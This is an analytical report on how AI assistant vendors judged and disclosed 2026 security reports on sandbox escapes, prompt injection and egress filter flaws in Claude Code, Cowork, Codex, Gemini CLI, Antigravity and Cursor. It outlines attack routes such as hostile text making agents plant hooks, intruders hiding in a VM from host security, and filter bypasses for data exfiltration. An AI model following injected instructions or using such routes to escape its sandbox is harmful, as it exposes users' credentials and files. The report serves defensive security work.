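A failed control stays broken until its vendor decides to fix it, and vendors do not consider every failure theirs to fix. In 2026 Anthropic declined Armadin's report on Cowork, closed Accomplish AI's report on SharedRoot without a direct fix, and accepted Weizman's report on Dispatch. Google accepted two reports on Antigravity but lowered their severity.

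### How a vendor judges a report

If a researcher reports that a malicious receipt made the program Cowork was using to total receipts read the user's saved passwords, the vendor checks whether its rules cover Cowork. It also checks whether it ever promised to keep the program from reading those passwords, because without that promise the program broke no security limit. The vendor then considers what the attacker needed beforehand. Almost anyone can send a receipt, but an attacker who must install malware first may already have done most of the damage. If the vendor accepts the report, it rates the severity by what the attacker gains and how easily.

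The researcher must also be able to repeat the attack. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that its staff can't reproduce. Reproducing an attack can be difficult when it depends on a model's behavior, as OpenAI's reviewers found with Fogel's report on Codex.

### Anthropic's written rules

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic moved vulnerability reports into a paid bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive such reports. Before then, Anthropic (2026) invited reports on "internet-facing information systems, applications, or websites" under its control. A desktop application doesn't fit that description well, although Anthropic did accept reports about Claude Code and fix the problems they described. The new rules mention Claude Code by name, and some directly concern sandbox escapes.

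Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files in the current folder without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that other software may then run some of those files, but holds the user who chose the mode responsible. Under its rules, the result is "not considered to be a vulnerability in Claude Code."

Cursor, by contrast, fixed the hook, Python and Git issues that Pillar Security reported, which all depended on other software in this way. The cases aren't quite the same, because Cursor's agent was in a sandbox, whereas Anthropic's rule concerns a mode for approving edits. Anthropic did treat it as a flaw when sandboxed code in Claude Code could create a missing settings file and plant hooks in it. This seems to be because Anthropic had promised to protect that file. It makes no such promise about every file that another program might run.

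Other rules mainly affect how much researchers earn for a report. Anthropic treats flaws in a research preview or beta as "non-core" for the first month. PromptArmor published its attack on Cowork two days after the product's release, so a similar report on a new preview would now fall within that month. If Anthropic responds to a report only by documenting the risk, the researcher may receive $100. Anthropic also expects to close many reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, because it is working on a broader fix. In the meantime, researchers have less reason to look for such flaws.

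### When prompt injection counts

The bounty rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic handles separately as model safety issues. They do not mention prompt injection, which involves a model following the wrong instructions but can let an attacker steal files.

According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classed Rehberger's 2025 report on uploads to an attacker's account as a "model safety issue" and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Anthropic later acknowledged that such exfiltration flaws are in scope.

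How a vendor classifies a report can affect what the public learns. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In its security programme, Anthropic supports publication but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation. If staff send a report to the wrong programme, affected companies may hear about the flaw later or not at all.

0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty programme for generative AI, distinguishes application flaws from model flaws more clearly. An injection counts as an application flaw if it makes an application read, write or run something without authority, and as a model flaw if it affects only the model's output. Under these rules, Rehberger's finding would have been an application flaw from the start.

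OpenAI, Google, Cursor and Microsoft have all accepted reports of attacks that begin with hostile instructions or a hostile add-on. They differ more in how they judge the consequences of an attack.

| Vendor | Report | What the attacker needs first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Armadin's attack on Cowork | Code on the host | Declined |
| Anthropic | SharedRoot | Code in the guest | Closed as informative |
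| Anthropic | Dispatch | A browser extension that can control claude.ai | Valid; Anthropic chose to retire the feature |
| Anthropic | CVE-2026-44470 | An ordinary account on the host | Fixed |
| Cursor | Hooks in Claude Code's format | Hostile text that the agent reads | Fixed |
| OpenAI | Git command in Codex | Hostile text that the agent reads | Fixed; bounty paid for high severity |
| Google | Two Antigravity findings | Hostile text, usually in a project the user trusts | Valid; severity lowered |
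| Microsoft | File-copying service in Copilot Cowork | A malicious Skill that the user adds | Mitigated |

The Docker finding is the best direct comparison because three vendors judged much the same weakness. Cursor judged it by its effect, OpenAI by Codex's default settings, and the Gemini CLI team by what its documentation already said. Each answer is reasonable by the vendor's own standard, but only Cursor's response changed what an attacker could do.

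### The Armadin dispute

According to SiliconANGLE, Armadin reported its attack on 20 March 2026, and Anthropic declined the report on 24 March because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That reason is sufficient only if code on the host can already steal the user's data without Cowork and the attack adds nothing else that Anthropic ought to prevent.

Nobody disputes that the attack starts with malware already running on the host, and for the most part, such malware doesn't need Cowork to steal the user's files. A company's firewall or security software might stop some of this theft, but Anthropic did not design Cowork to protect the host from such malware. The dispute is therefore about what the attack adds to what the malware could already do.

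The evidence is strongest for concealment, because the attack lets an intruder work where the host's security software can't monitor. Elastic's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, a detection rule for security teams, classes the related disk-image attack as a way to evade defences for the same reason. But the first stage of Armadin's attack is visible on the host, where Armadin advises companies to watch for it, and SiliconANGLE mentions no test of whether a particular security product missed the later stages.

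Armadin's code ran inside Anthropic's own signed program, so the Cowork service accepted its requests as genuine. The demonstration doesn't establish that a company's firewall or other security tools would also treat the code as trusted.

Armadin could run commands as any existing account in the guest, so an intruder could presumably enter the user's other sessions. That access is probably less valuable, because those sessions work on the same user's files, which code on the host could usually open anyway. It would be more valuable if two people shared a computer and one could enter the other's sessions, but SiliconANGLE describes no such test.

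Removing the egress filter adds the least, because code on the host already has an internet connection.

Anthropic was right that the attack gives little new access to data, but calling it "not a security issue" goes too far. Companies rely on their security software to find intruders, and Cowork gives an intruder somewhere to hide from it. The service could refuse the two dangerous settings with little inconvenience to users, so the flaw seems worth fixing even if its severity is low.

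Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) nor its bounty rules of May 2026 expressly excludes attacks that need code on the host, which was the reason Anthropic gave. Both exclude "physical compromise or intrusions", which might cover malware if read broadly. The older policy also listed privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights they did not have, among the flaws it covered. Armadin could reasonably have expected a different answer.

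### Prior access in other reports

Anthropic has accepted other reports in which the attacker already had some access. The flaw described in Vulners' *CVE-2026-44470* required an account on the host, but Anthropic fixed it, presumably because an attacker could use it to gain higher privileges there.

The Dispatch flaw is similar. The attacker needs a malicious extension in the victim's browser, which is already a serious compromise, but such an extension can't normally run programs on the computer. Weizman reported it on 14 May 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged the flaw as valid.

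Anthropic responded by retiring Dispatch, but the similar routes that Weizman described in Cowork sessions and Remote Control remain. A vendor can accept a report and remove the affected feature but still leave customers exposed through other features with the same design.

In practice, Anthropic seems to compare the attacker's rights before and after the attack. This would explain why it accepted CVE-2026-44470 and Dispatch but declined Armadin's report. It does not explain the decision on SharedRoot.

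### SharedRoot and the word "patched"

Anthropic's objection to Armadin's report doesn't apply to SharedRoot, because the attacker started inside the guest and ended with access to the user's files on the host.

SharedRoot also broke a limit that Anthropic had described publicly. In its May article on containment, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude could damage the workspace, and that the design aimed to "make sure that's the only thing it can reach" until the user added connectors.

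Anthropic nevertheless closed the report as "informative", a status that HackerOne uses for reports that contain useful information but don't require an immediate fix. Neither The Next Web nor SOCRadar quotes a fuller explanation from the company. SOCRadar describes the researchers' further recommendations as defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection, but doesn't make clear whether that description came from Anthropic or the researchers.

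The verdict might reflect Anthropic's rule on zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers or researchers discover before a patch exists. Anthropic excludes widely publicised ones from rewards until a patch has been available for 30 days. Under another clause, which is hard to reconcile with this, it decides case by case when the patch is less than seven days old. SharedRoot used a Linux kernel flaw, and on 21 July, two days before the disclosure, Ubuntu still listed several kernel versions as vulnerable or awaiting a fix. But the rule could apply only to the kernel part of the attack. Anthropic designed the wide file share itself, and a rule about rewards doesn't prevent the company from fixing it.

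News reports disagree on whether Anthropic fixed the Claude Cowork sandbox escape, and the confusion seems to come from one article in The Hacker News. Victor Wynne's *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork* quotes the article as giving the number of users affected "prior to it being patched" and then reporting that Anthropic had closed the case without issuing a fix. 9to5Mac repeated the claim that it was patched and added that some users remained at risk. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* called the issue partially mitigated. According to The Next Web, the version released afterwards avoided the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default.

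The evidence supports a changed default rather than a patch. None of these accounts identifies a version of Claude Desktop that narrowed the file share. The day after the disclosure, SOCRadar advised people to avoid local sessions with sensitive files until there was clear guidance on a fix. "Patched" may refer to the new default or to fixes for the Linux kernel.

Anthropic gave other reasons for moving Cowork to the cloud. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, reproduces an October post by Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic. Rieseberg writes that users disliked how much disk space and battery power the local virtual machine used and how it affected performance, and that their work stopped when they closed the laptop. He doesn't mention SharedRoot. He also describes the virtual machine as containing "just the data you explicitly added to your session", although Accomplish AI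 had reported more than two months earlier that an attacker with root in the guest could reach more than that. A company that still uses local sessions should not assume that Anthropic has fixed them.

### Antigravity and the malicious folder

Google accepted both of Pillar's Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities, then lowered their severity because it considered the flaws "difficult to exploit". For the Seatbelt finding, Cohen and colleagues quote Google's explanation that an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web, citing Neowin, reports that Google patched neither flaw.

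A good argument for Google's position is that developers who trust a project usually go on to build it and install the packages it needs, which already means running other people's code. Anthropic similarly observes that Claude Code's users install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. An attacker may therefore not need the agent to run malicious code from a hostile project.

Developers turn on a sandbox so that the agent can work with less risk. Trusting a folder lets the agent work there, but it shouldn't also mean agreeing that anything the agent writes may run on the host. Hostile text can also come from someone other than the project's owner. Cohen and colleagues include issues, dependencies, logs and web pages among the things an agent routinely reads, so a developer could trust a legitimate project and still expose the agent to an attacker's instructions.

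A low risk for each user can also add up. If one in 10,000 unfamiliar projects were hostile, a developer who opened 100 a year would have about a 1% chance of opening a hostile one. In a company with 1,000 such developers, about ten would do so each year. These numbers are illustrative, and the model might still refuse the instructions, but an attacker who publishes a hostile project can wait for people to open it.

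There is a better reason to lower a finding's severity when the attack works only if the user has changed certain settings. Google downgraded both the Seatbelt finding and the one about editor settings. The Seatbelt finding affected only people who had turned off Secure Mode and other checks. The editor settings finding is harder to discount because it bypassed Secure Mode itself.

Cursor's hook flaw also depended on an agent following hostile instructions, and it had a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. The need for a trusted folder probably justifies a somewhat lower score, since the attack can't affect someone who never exposes the agent to hostile content, but it is a weak reason to leave the flaw unfixed.

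### Security boundaries and convenience features

A security boundary is a limit that a vendor promises to defend against a particular kind of attacker and to fix if it fails. A convenience feature may reduce prompts or prevent accidents, but the vendor doesn't promise that it will stop hostile code. The same mechanism can serve either purpose, so a buyer can't tell which it is from the technology alone.

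Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has blurred the distinction. In one version of its security page, Anthropic calls the limit on writing outside the project "a clear security boundary". In another, Anthropic explains that the folder boundary "is a permission prompt" and that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. The second description is much more useful because it identifies the action that removes the protection.

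MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 CERT-FR, the French government's incident-response centre, advised against using autonomous personal assistants on workstations in their current state. The advice applies until the products are stable and proven, so MacSouverain reads it as an opinion about the products at that date rather than a permanent ban. CERT-FR's advice covers Claude Cowork but does not mention Claude Code, even though Cowork's local form is more strongly isolated than Claude Code.

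Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies that want to use these assistants ask which files the agent can write, which host programs trust those files, which local services the agent can reach and which commands run without approval. The answers would help a buyer find gaps, but wouldn't show which ones the vendor considers itself responsible for closing.

For each sandbox, the vendor should therefore state where it assumes the attacker starts, what that attacker must not be able to reach, and which settings this protection depends on. It should also commit to fixing any failure of that protection. Anthropic could state, for example, that code in Cowork's local virtual machine can't reach files outside the connected folders even with root access, but that Anthropic doesn't protect the virtual machine from malware running as the user on the host. SharedRoot would then clearly count as a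 vulnerability, and Armadin's attack would not. Companies would know that they need their own way to detect intruders who hide in the virtual machine.

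## How fixes are released and announced

A vendor that accepts a report still has to fix the flaw, get the fix onto users' computers and decide what to tell them. These steps can be months apart. Anthropic fixed the hostname flaw in Claude Code's network filter in March 2026, but users learned of it in May from the researcher Aonan Guan and the press.

### From private report to public notice

Security researchers and software companies usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and holds back the details so the vendor can release a fix first. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so a vendor can't delay publication forever by doing nothing.

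CVE-2026-25725, the flaw that let sandboxed code create a missing Claude Code settings file, went through every stage. Kalendarov and colleagues reported it on 5 January 2026. At this point users don't know the flaw exists, so they can take only general precautions, such as keeping credentials off a machine where an agent works.

Anthropic triaged the report the next day, checking the claim and deciding how urgent it was. Triage took longer for the flaw in Codex's trusted Git commands. Fogel reported it on 7 January. The outside reviewers asked for proof and received a video of the attack, and on 22 January OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a fix.

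Anthropic released its fix on 21 January, 16 days after the report. Anyone who updated was safe from new attacks, but the notice explaining why the update mattered did not appear until more than two weeks later.

On 6 February Anthropic paid a bounty, and the CVE and advisory appeared. Companies could then search their computers for versions older than 2.1.2, and users could look for damage the update had not undone. If an attacker had already planted a hook in a project, the fixed version would probably still run it, because the hook looks like any other project setting. Kalendarov and colleagues advise users to check their project settings for hooks they don't recognise.

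The researchers published their full technical account in April. Such accounts help other vendors find the same mistake and help security teams test their defences, but attackers can also learn the method from them. Pillar Security therefore waited until 20 July to describe the Git flaw that OpenAI had fixed on 4 February.

### Publishing without a fix

Google acknowledged Cymulate's report on Gemini CLI's container on the day it arrived, 7 January. When the 90-day deadline passed on 7 April, Google had neither fixed the flaws nor told the researchers what it had decided, so Cymulate published its findings. It is unclear whether Google has fixed the flaws since. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 contains security changes, but Google made them in response to a report from other researchers.

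Cursor handled another report worse. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a flaw in Cursor on Windows that lets a hostile project run code when a developer opens the project. Mindgard reported it on 15 December 2025, but an automated invitation to Cursor's bounty programme failed, and the report took a month to reach the right system. HackerOne closed it as "informative" the next day, then reopened it after reproducing the attack. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April, but Cursor did not reply, and the flaw was still there when Mindgard published in July.

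Mindgard argues that continued silence would have left users wrongly assuming they were safe. Publication let them take precautions, such as opening unfamiliar projects only in a disposable virtual machine, but it also exposed an unfixed flaw to attackers. A public warning seems justified after seven months without a fix, though Mindgard could have recommended using a virtual machine without publishing the full method.

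Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about whether there is anything to fix. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, told OpenAI about a Codex flaw on 24 February. OpenAI replied that the flaw was not in Codex's default product. On 28 April, the Zero Day Initiative published an advisory whose only advice was to restrict use of the product.

A later Codex report had a better outcome. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers reported on 2 June. Zero Day Initiative published the advisory on 10 September, with a CVE and an update from OpenAI.

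### How long repairs took

The table gives the time from the first report to a fix that users could install. Where the exact date is not public, it gives a limit on that time.

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | First public notice | Time to repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty allowlist, Claude Code | November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | December 2025, for the library only | About a week | SecurityWeek, GitLab |
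| Missing settings file, Claude Code | 5 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 16 days | Kalendarov and colleagues |
| Hostname flaw, Claude Code | Found by Anthropic | 31 March 2026, by Anthropic's account | 20 May 2026, from Guan | Unknown | SecurityWeek |
| File upload, Cowork | By October 2025, for Claude's chat service | After mid-January 2026 | October 2025, from Rehberger | At least two months | PromptArmor |
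| Trusted Git command, Codex | 7 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 20 July 2026, from Pillar | 28 days | Fogel |
| Disputed escape, Codex | 24 February 2026 | None by 28 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | At least 63 days | Zero Day Initiative |
| Hostile folder, Codex | 2 June 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Up to 100 days | Zero Day Initiative |
| Container flaws, Gemini CLI | 7 January 2026 | None by 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026, from Cymulate | At least 90 days | Kalendarov and colleagues |
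| Hostile project, Cursor on Windows | 15 December 2025 | None by 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, from Mindgard | At least seven months | Mindgard |

These times are a poor basis for ranking the vendors, because researchers are more likely to write about a slow or silent vendor and some repairs are much larger than others. *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors* describes a flaw that was reported to Cursor on 11 August 2025 and fixed only in January 2026. In between, Cursor called the flaw a "systemic issue" and began two larger projects to deal with it. A broad repair may protect users from more attacks than a quick patch, but users remain exposed until it is released.

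The same vendor can also fix some flaws faster than others. Anthropic took 16 days to fix the missing settings file flaw, which had a narrow cause and an obvious remedy. It was slower to fix the upload flaw in Claude's chat service, which it had already acknowledged when it released Cowork with the same weakness. That fix required a new check on whose account a request used, and Anthropic had first classed the report as a model safety issue.

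Pillar's findings in Cursor show a different delay, between the fix and its announcement. Cursor fixed the hook flaw in version 3.0.0. Mindgard was testing version 3.2.16 by 30 April 2026, so the fix was already out, but the record for CVE-2026-48124 appeared only on 15 June, according to the GCVE vulnerability database. When Cohen and colleagues published in July, CVEs were still pending for two of the fixed flaws, one in Cursor and one in Codex. The Codex flaw had been fixed more than five months earlier, and Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* still listed it without a CVE on 21 July.

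### Who gets the repair and who hears about it

Claude Code normally updates itself. The advisory for CVE-2026-25725, which GitLab reproduces, told users on automatic updates that they already had the fix and advised everyone else to install it. Anthropic can also retire old versions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), it forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update after a flaw allowed Claude Code to read a file and send its contents out without asking. Automatic updates protect people who don't read advisories, but those people may not learn that they were exposed.

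Companies often pin a version, meaning they install one release they have tested and block newer ones. This prevents an update from breaking their tools, but it also leaves them with every flaw the vendor fixes later. These companies therefore depend on notices to know when they have to update.

Individual users of Codex's command-line program are in a similar position. Rapoport (2026) points out in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt* that the program doesn't update itself, and a running session keeps its old version after the user installs a new one. Rapoport, who works for Backslash Security, read the notes for 14 stable releases from 30 April to 18 June 2026 and the code changes behind them. He lists 12 repairs or improvements to Codex's security limits, none of which had a CVE.

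Several of these fixes bear directly on data theft. Before version 0.136.0, commands that Codex considered safe could read files that an administrator had blocked. Before 0.139.0, Codex's sandbox did not consistently force network traffic through the company's proxy. A company that stayed on 0.135.0 could therefore have had gaps in both its file and network rules. Version 0.141.0 fixed a hook that reported blocking a tool's result while the running script still received it. Before then, an administrator checking the hook's records would have concluded that the control worked.

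Rapoport found no evidence that anyone had exploited these flaws, and he credits OpenAI with finding and fixing them. OpenAI disclosed the repairs in its release notes, each of which links to an explanation. But a security team would have had to read all of the notes and decide which changes mattered. An advisory identifies the important changes for every team, and vulnerability scanners can use it automatically.

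Pinning a version also affects automated jobs that run an assistant on a server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* reproduces a Google advisory about Gemini CLI's integration with GitHub. By default, these GitHub jobs use the latest Gemini CLI, so they get the fix automatically. Teams that pin a version have to update it themselves, and Google also encourages them to review their job settings.

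Security notices are harder to match to products when an assistant bundles many smaller packages. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, comes from a package called sandbox-runtime. A developer who built something else with that package might get a warning from a dependency scanner, but someone who only installed Claude Code has no reason to know the package's name. A fix to the package also doesn't protect that user until Anthropic ships a version of Claude Code that includes it.

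A flaw can have a CVE without any notice from the vendor, as with the one in Cowork's disk image. Users then can't easily check whether updating past version 1.2278.0, as Rapid7 advises, is enough to protect them.

### The dispute over Claude Code's network flaws

Guan's complaint concerns both flaws in Claude Code's filter. The first, CVE-2025-66479, made an empty allowlist permit everything. GitLab's copy of the advisory names only sandbox-runtime and credits another developer, Ben Drucker, with the report. Guan had shown that the flaw affected Claude Code and asked for a separate CVE. Lyons reported in The Register's *Even Claude agrees* (2026) that Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". Guan says the release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code mentioned only a change to the proxy's DNS handling.

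The second was the hostname flaw, which has no CVE. Guan says Anthropic also left it out of the release notes. He reported it through HackerOne on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of something its own staff had found.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had published the fix in sandbox-runtime's public code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. It told Lyons that "anyone can view" the change. Guan objects that users had set a network limit and nobody told them it had failed. He does not dispute that Anthropic found the flaw first.

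Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version, while Anthropic gives 2.1.88. Neither SecurityWeek nor Lyons explains the difference. Both sides agree that 2.1.90 is safe, so the difference hardly matters to someone updating now, but a company that had pinned 2.1.88 or 2.1.89 would need to know whether its version was safe. An advisory would normally settle this by listing the affected versions.

Anthropic's argument about the library is reasonable with respect to CVE numbering. A flaw in shared code can have one CVE, and giving each product that contains the code its own number could make one flaw look like several. But the advisory could have kept that number and listed Claude Code among the affected products. Guan told Lyons that vendors may reasonably differ on when to issue CVEs, but that "the advisory is a must."

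The public code change is a weaker answer because it helps only people who already suspect a problem and can read the code. Attackers may be more likely than ordinary users to look there. By Anthropic's dates, the fix was public for four days before Claude Code users could install it, so an attacker who understood the change could have exploited the flaw during that time.

Anthropic does publish advisories for Claude Code's sandbox, including the one for the missing settings file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) reproduces another, from 21 April, about symbolic links that could make Claude Code write outside the workspace. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) covers another escape, announced on 24 July, that involved how Claude Code handled Git folders. Both entries name Claude Code and the first safe version. The silence about the hostname flaw therefore did not reflect a general policy of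 hiding sandbox failures.

All three of these advisories credit an outside researcher, whereas Anthropic says it found the hostname flaw itself. Perhaps only outside reports start the process that leads to an advisory. That would explain the difference, but three cases are too few to establish it. In July 2026 the library's own list still had only one entry, GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, which concerns the empty allowlist.

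Official warnings about the hostname flaw had to rely on the press. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, cites SecurityWeek's article as its source. The alert came out on 21 May, 51 days after the release that Anthropic says contained the fix.

### The case for and against quiet repairs

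A vendor has good reasons not to announce a flaw on the day it releases the fix. Attackers can use an advisory to find the flaw, and some users will still have the old version. With automatic updates, most people may be safe within days, so a short delay does them little harm. Vendors also fix many small weaknesses that nobody has exploited. If they issued an urgent warning for each one, users might stop reading the warnings, much as they stop reading permission prompts.

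These arguments support waiting and being selective, but they don't justify saying nothing about a flaw that removed a limit users had chosen. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, especially when the code is public. Without an announcement, companies that pin versions may see no reason to update and leave the flaw in place.

Vendors need to announce a broken egress filter even after everyone has updated, because the update can't recover data that has already leaked. Suppose a developer had allowed all of Google's subdomains in Claude Code and kept a cloud access key in an ordinary file. If an attacker had used hidden instructions in a document and the hostname flaw to steal that key in February, the update on 31 March would have stopped further thefts by this route, but the stolen key would have kept working until the developer replaced it.

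The developer therefore needs to know the dates, the affected versions and the settings at risk. With that information, a company can search its network records for connections from developers' computers to unfamiliar servers, then replace any keys that sandboxed commands could read, starting with those that open the most data.

Delay makes this search harder. If a company kept its network records for 90 days and first heard of the flaw on 20 May, its records would go back only to 19 February. The flaw had been in Claude Code since 20 October, so the first four months would be missing. The company would have to replace keys without being able to check whether anyone had taken them.

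The OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that there are no confirmed reports of exploitation. This is weak evidence that no one exploited the flaw, because users who didn't know about it had no reason to look for signs of an attack, and a theft might have looked like ordinary traffic from Claude Code's proxy.

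Guan advises anyone who used a wildcard allowlist on a machine with credentials to "treat that window as a potential exfiltration event." This seems sensible for people who also let the agent read documents or code from strangers, since replacing a few keys is usually much less trouble than dealing with a theft. Someone who listed only exact hostnames has less reason to act. Without an official notice, users have to work out for themselves which group they belong to.

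Guan also says that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one." That goes too far as a general rule, because the sandbox still limited which files commands could change, and its network filter still stopped ordinary tools from reaching unlisted sites. But he is right about users who gave the agent more freedom because they trusted the filter. They took a risk they would otherwise have avoided, and they most need to know that the filter failed.

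Anthropic handled the missing settings file flaw better. It released the fix, allowed about two weeks for automatic updates to reach users, and then published an advisory that named Claude Code. It could have done the same for the hostname flaw by mid-April, which would have given users five more weeks of records to search.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 as planned, according to the page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Most of the Act's other rules apply from December 2027.

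Manufacturers have to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor is using. The other is a severe incident that affects the security of the product. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
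- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

The reports go through a single online platform to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The act covers software that connects directly or indirectly to a network, which appears to include Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity when they are offered in the EU. The reporting duty also applies to products already on the market, and publishing a product's code doesn't necessarily remove it. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, must also report to the extent that they help develop the product. OpenAI would probably count as the manufacturer of Codex, and Google as the manufacturer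 of Gemini CLI, because they offer these tools as part of a business.

The law also treats bundled libraries differently than Anthropic did with CVE-2025-66479. If attackers exploit a flaw in another company's component, the maker of the final product must report the flaw once it confirms its own product is affected. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and sandbox-runtime, so it could hardly avoid a report on Claude Code by attributing the flaw to the library.

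But on the known facts, the duty would not have applied to the hostname flaw even if the law had been in force. According to TechTarget, the rules exclude ordinary patches and flaws the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits them. A researcher's demonstration is not malicious exploitation, so most of the flaws researchers reported in desktop assistants in 2026 would also fall outside it. Manufacturers can report such flaws voluntarily.

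Theft through an approved destination is harder to classify. If an attacker used hidden instructions to make the assistant upload a client's files to a permitted site, the vendor might argue that its product had no vulnerability. TechTarget's description of severe incidents includes events that compromise sensitive data, so the rules might cover such a theft, depending on the case.

Manufacturers must notify users as well as the authorities, according to Sorena's guide to the reporting rules, but only about exploited flaws and severe incidents. A vendor that has no evidence of an attack can therefore repair a broken egress filter without telling anyone. That should change in December 2027, when the act will require manufacturers to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, with a limited option to delay until users have had a chance to update.
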